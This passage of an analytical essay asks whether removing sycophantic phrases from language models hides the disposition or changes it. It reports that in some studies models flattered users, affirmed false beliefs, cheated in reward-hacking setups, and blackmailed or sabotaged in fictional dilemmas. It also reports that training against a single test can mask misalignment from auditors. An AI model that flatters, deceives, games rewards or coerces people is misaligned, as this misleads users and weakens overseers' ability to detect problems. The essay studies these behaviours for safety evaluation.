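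Developers can use directions in a model's internal activity to look for a disposition even when no stock phrase reveals it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Given a plain-language description of a trait, the method automatically computes a direction from the difference between two groups of answers, as in the formula above. A developer can then monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activity points in that direction, or suppress it by subtracting the direction.

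But a vector for "sycophancy" in general may combine several behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that subtracting averages yields a direction that overlaps with each behavior mixed into the examples. This is probably why earlier researchers could raise or lower sycophancy as if it were one thing. A lower reading on such a vector could therefore mean less praise, less false agreement or both, and a developer would need a separate vector for each to tell which.

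### Warmer wording and more mistakes

The second premise is that changing the words does not change the behavior. The best evidence against it comes from an experiment that made models warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on 3,667 answers from real conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to add empathy, informality and validating language, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts.

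The warmer models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the models and conditions with the largest increases.

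The effect was larger when the models had an opportunity to be sycophantic. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the message also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 for messages with neither. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

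Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after they adjusted for length. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone couldn't explain why the warm models did worse.

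So training a model on a different manner can change how often it endorses a falsehood, which is hard to reconcile with the second premise in its simplest form. This is still consistent with the finding that praise and agreement have separate directions, because an experimenter can steer a model along one direction at a time, whereas training text also changes whatever tends to accompany the new manner. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that a model trained toward one may also learn to give up some of the other.

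The experiment is less informative about removing a tic than about adding one. Cold training barely changed the accuracy of two of the three models, and only Llama-70B improved slightly. If removing warmth altogether has so little effect, removing one opening phrase seems unlikely to improve accuracy much. The cold answers also differed from the warm ones in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of "You're absolutely right" or any other single expression.

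### Instructions against a trained tendency

A system prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so it might hide a disposition without changing it. Zhao and colleagues tested how well an instruction can suppress a learned tendency. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. They then gave the fine-tuned model and the original an instruction either to refuse such requests or to accept them. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model accepted.

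| Model | No system prompt | Told to refuse | Told to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

The instruction to refuse prevented nearly three-quarters of the harmful answers, so it changed far more than the wording. But it didn't bring the rate back to zero, because the trained tendency remained and about one answer in four was still harmful. Similarly, the original model resisted about a quarter of the harmful requests even when told to accept them all.

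In the reward-hacking experiment described earlier, telling the model not to cheat had no visible effect. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 53.6% of its answers under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating and in 49.8% under the prompt used in training.

The prompts in both experiments named the behavior itself, so they had a better chance of working than most phrase bans do. A comparable instruction for sycophancy would tell the model to reject false claims. Banning "You're absolutely right" is closer to telling a model that accepts harmful requests not to begin its answers with "Certainly", which it could obey while still helping with those requests.

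### Training that stops at the trained cases

Training against a symptom can have the same weakness. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where the model works toward a goal and gets a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

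The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also included open reasoning about ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training examples.

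The concealment argument also applies to test scores. A score of zero on the blackmail test showed how the model behaved on that test but gave little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. If a developer trained directly against "You're absolutely right", the phrase's absence could mislead observers in the same way.

Another approach generalized better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. With a small fraction of the training text, the model did about as well on the original test and better on the broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%.

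If sycophancy works like this, useful training examples would show a model checking a user's claim and explaining what is right or wrong about it. Examples that just leave out the effusive opening would be closer to the first attempt. This is only an analogy, because blackmail in a fictional company and a friendly phrase are very different behaviors. The overuse of "delve" is also a narrow problem, and Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

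The effects of even broad training may not last. In one part of the work on Claude, researchers trained base models on documents about Anthropic's values and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for a similar idea. The effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and they didn't carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. On those tests, training on documents about well-behaved AI led to about the same scores as training on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

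Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that in Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalizes poorly and efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer who trains away an effusive phrase should therefore expect the change to be narrow until tests in other settings show otherwise.

### What people would stop noticing

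The third premise is partly true. OpenAI found the faulty reward behind the goblins only because people had noticed an odd word.

But a phrase that appears everywhere is almost useless as a warning about a particular answer, for the same reason that the effusive model's praise was uninformative in the earlier example. Removing the phrase would take away a reason to investigate the model, but it would barely affect people's ability to pick out wrong answers.

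Much excessive praise also contains no stock phrase. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that excessive praise mostly consisted of calling ordinary work insightful or sophisticated. Praise for insight was excessive in 17% to 43% of responses, depending on the model, while praise for completing a task was excessive in 4% to 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, called a shallow moral argument "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". A ban on "Great question" would not prevent answers like this.

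The clearest sign of the disposition in that study was how little the models' praise varied with the quality of the user's contribution. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by how much praise the contribution deserved. Deserved praise rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, from 0.04 to 8.12 on their scale, but the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. An observer who knows how good the contributions were can detect this pattern whatever words the model uses.

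Their measure also identifies excess praise much better than asking a model does. Given a random pair of one excessive and one acceptable response, it ranked the excessive one higher 92% of the time. GPT-5.4, asked to judge sycophancy from the full conversation, did so 70% of the time. Counting praise without considering whether the user deserved it achieved 85%. Explicit praise is therefore a good clue to excessive praise, and a developer who suppressed it would lose some of that information while also removing some of the problem.

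Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. According to Wu and colleagues, the company defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Automated investigators scored each model's sycophancy from 1 (least) to 10 in roughly 4,000 investigations. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, compared with 1.77 for its predecessor, Opus 5.

The difference of 0.17 could result from 17% of the investigations moving from a score of 2 to a score of 1, or from about 2% moving from 10 to 1. The second would be far more important, because serious cases would have disappeared. The average also combines praise, agreement and apology, so one could have improved while another got worse. Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the averages, and the scores can't be used to calculate how common these behaviors are in everyday conversations.

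The audit also can't show whether Opus 5.5 has a weaker disposition or just plainer wording, because the model's style changed at the same time. If the automated investigators' scores depend on effusive language, as several existing measures of sycophancy do, some of the improvement could come from style alone. It would be more informative to rewrite the answers in the same neutral tone before scoring them, and to report praise, agreement and apology separately.

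Lindsey expects people to catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Models increasingly work things out without putting their reasoning into words, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor internal activity directly. If these methods become reliable, developers will depend less on a model's phrasing to notice a disposition, but ordinary users won't have access to the methods.

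### When the words change the behavior

The opposite view is that removing the phrase improves the answer itself. "You're absolutely right" is a false statement when the user is wrong, so removing it does some good even if nothing else changes. The phrase may also affect the rest of the answer, because a model predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. After telling a user they are right, it may be less likely to explain why they're wrong.

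Counting answers can't establish whether this happens. Suppose users make wrong claims, and the model opens half its answers with "You're absolutely right". It accepts the claim in 80% of those answers and 20% of the others, so it accepts 50% overall. If the opening causes the difference, banning it would lower the overall share to 20%. If the opening has no effect, and the model just uses it more often when it is already going to accept the claim, the share would stay at 50%.

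An experiment could separate the two possibilities. A researcher would start each of the model's answers with either "You're absolutely right" or a neutral phrase like "On that point", chosen at random, then let the model continue. If the model accepted more wrong claims after "You're absolutely right", the words themselves would be causing the difference. The result might vary by model, since one that reasons before answering may have already reached a conclusion before the opening.

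Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence that a model's manner can affect its accuracy even without retraining. When they told three models to be warmer, accuracy often fell, although the effect was weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. An instruction to be less effusive might therefore make some models a little more accurate, but the study didn't test that.

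Changing a model's wording could also change how much people rely on it. Experiments by Sun and Wang and by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest, though not conclusively, that people find agreement more trustworthy when it comes without compliments or warmth. If so, a model that drops the compliments but keeps agreeing will be more persuasive, and users will trust it more when it's wrong.

So suppression might make a model slightly less likely to endorse a mistake, but also make people more likely to believe the endorsements that remain. Whether users end up better off depends on the size of each effect. If a model endorsed 10% fewer mistakes but people were 20% more likely to believe each remaining endorsement, the number of mistakes they believed would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

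### Testing for concealment

The removal experiments described in the previous section mainly counted phrases and scored the quality of the writing, so they leave open what happened to agreement. A direct test would measure the phrase and the disposition before and after each kind of removal. It needs three numbers:

- I, the share of answers that contain the phrase or an obvious variant of it
- F, the share of wrong claims that the model endorses
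- T, the share of right claims that the model endorses

F measures unsupported agreement. T is needed because a model could lower F by disagreeing with everyone. The researcher should use only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did. The answers should be checkable, so that software can compare the model's conclusion with the user's claim and ignore the tone.

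The same questions would go to several versions of one model:

- the original
- one with a system prompt that bans the phrase
- one with a system prompt that asks it to check every claim and doesn't mention the phrase
- one with a sampler that blocks the phrase
- one that the researcher has fine-tuned to avoid the phrase
- one that the researcher has retrained with a corrected reward or corrected data
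- one that the researcher has fine-tuned to avoid an unrelated word, such as "tapestry"

The last version is a control, because any fine-tuning can have side effects. A change that also appeared in the "tapestry" version would have little to do with the effusive phrase. The following results are invented to show how to read the three numbers together.

| Outcome | I | F | T | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
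| Original model | 60% | 30% | 95% | Starting point |
| Phrase gone, agreement unchanged | 3% | 29% | 95% | The disposition remains |
| Phrase gone, less false agreement | 3% | 10% | 94% | The disposition is weaker |
| Phrase gone, less agreement of any kind | 3% | 10% | 70% | The model has become contrary |
| Phrase unchanged, less false agreement | 57% | 10% | 95% | The phrase was mostly a habit |

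The number of questions matters because the important changes may be small. If the answers were independent, a researcher would need about 1,250 wrong claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in F from 30% to 25%. Fewer would be enough if every version answered the same questions and the analysis compared the versions on each question.

The questions should also cover settings that the removal method didn't target. Some should have the user push back after a correction, and some should have the user mention being sad, since Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gap when users expressed sadness. A version that resists false claims in short factual exchanges but gives in during an emotional conversation would have the same weakness that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed in the blackmail tests.

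Praise should be measured separately, for example with the earlier comparison between an anonymous business plan and the same plan presented as the user's own. The measure of excess praise from *Sycophantic Praise* would serve a similar purpose for open-ended answers. The researcher should also give every version the same request, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that adding "What do you think?" to a message more than doubled GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise, from 7.1% to 15.2%.

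These measurements would test the first two premises, but testing the third requires human readers. Volunteers could read 20 answers from one version, without being told which claims were true, and then estimate how often the model had agreed with a mistake. If F was the same for two versions but readers of the version without the phrase gave lower estimates, suppressing the phrase would have hidden the disposition from them. If their estimates were as good as the other readers', they must have been using other clues.

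F and T would be of little use for "goblin". OpenAI could instead compare models trained with and without the Nerdy reward. It could count other features that a playful persona might encourage, such as metaphors, jokes and an overfamiliar tone, in answers to people who never chose the persona. If the reward had made these features more common too, a filter for creature words would have left most of its effects in place.
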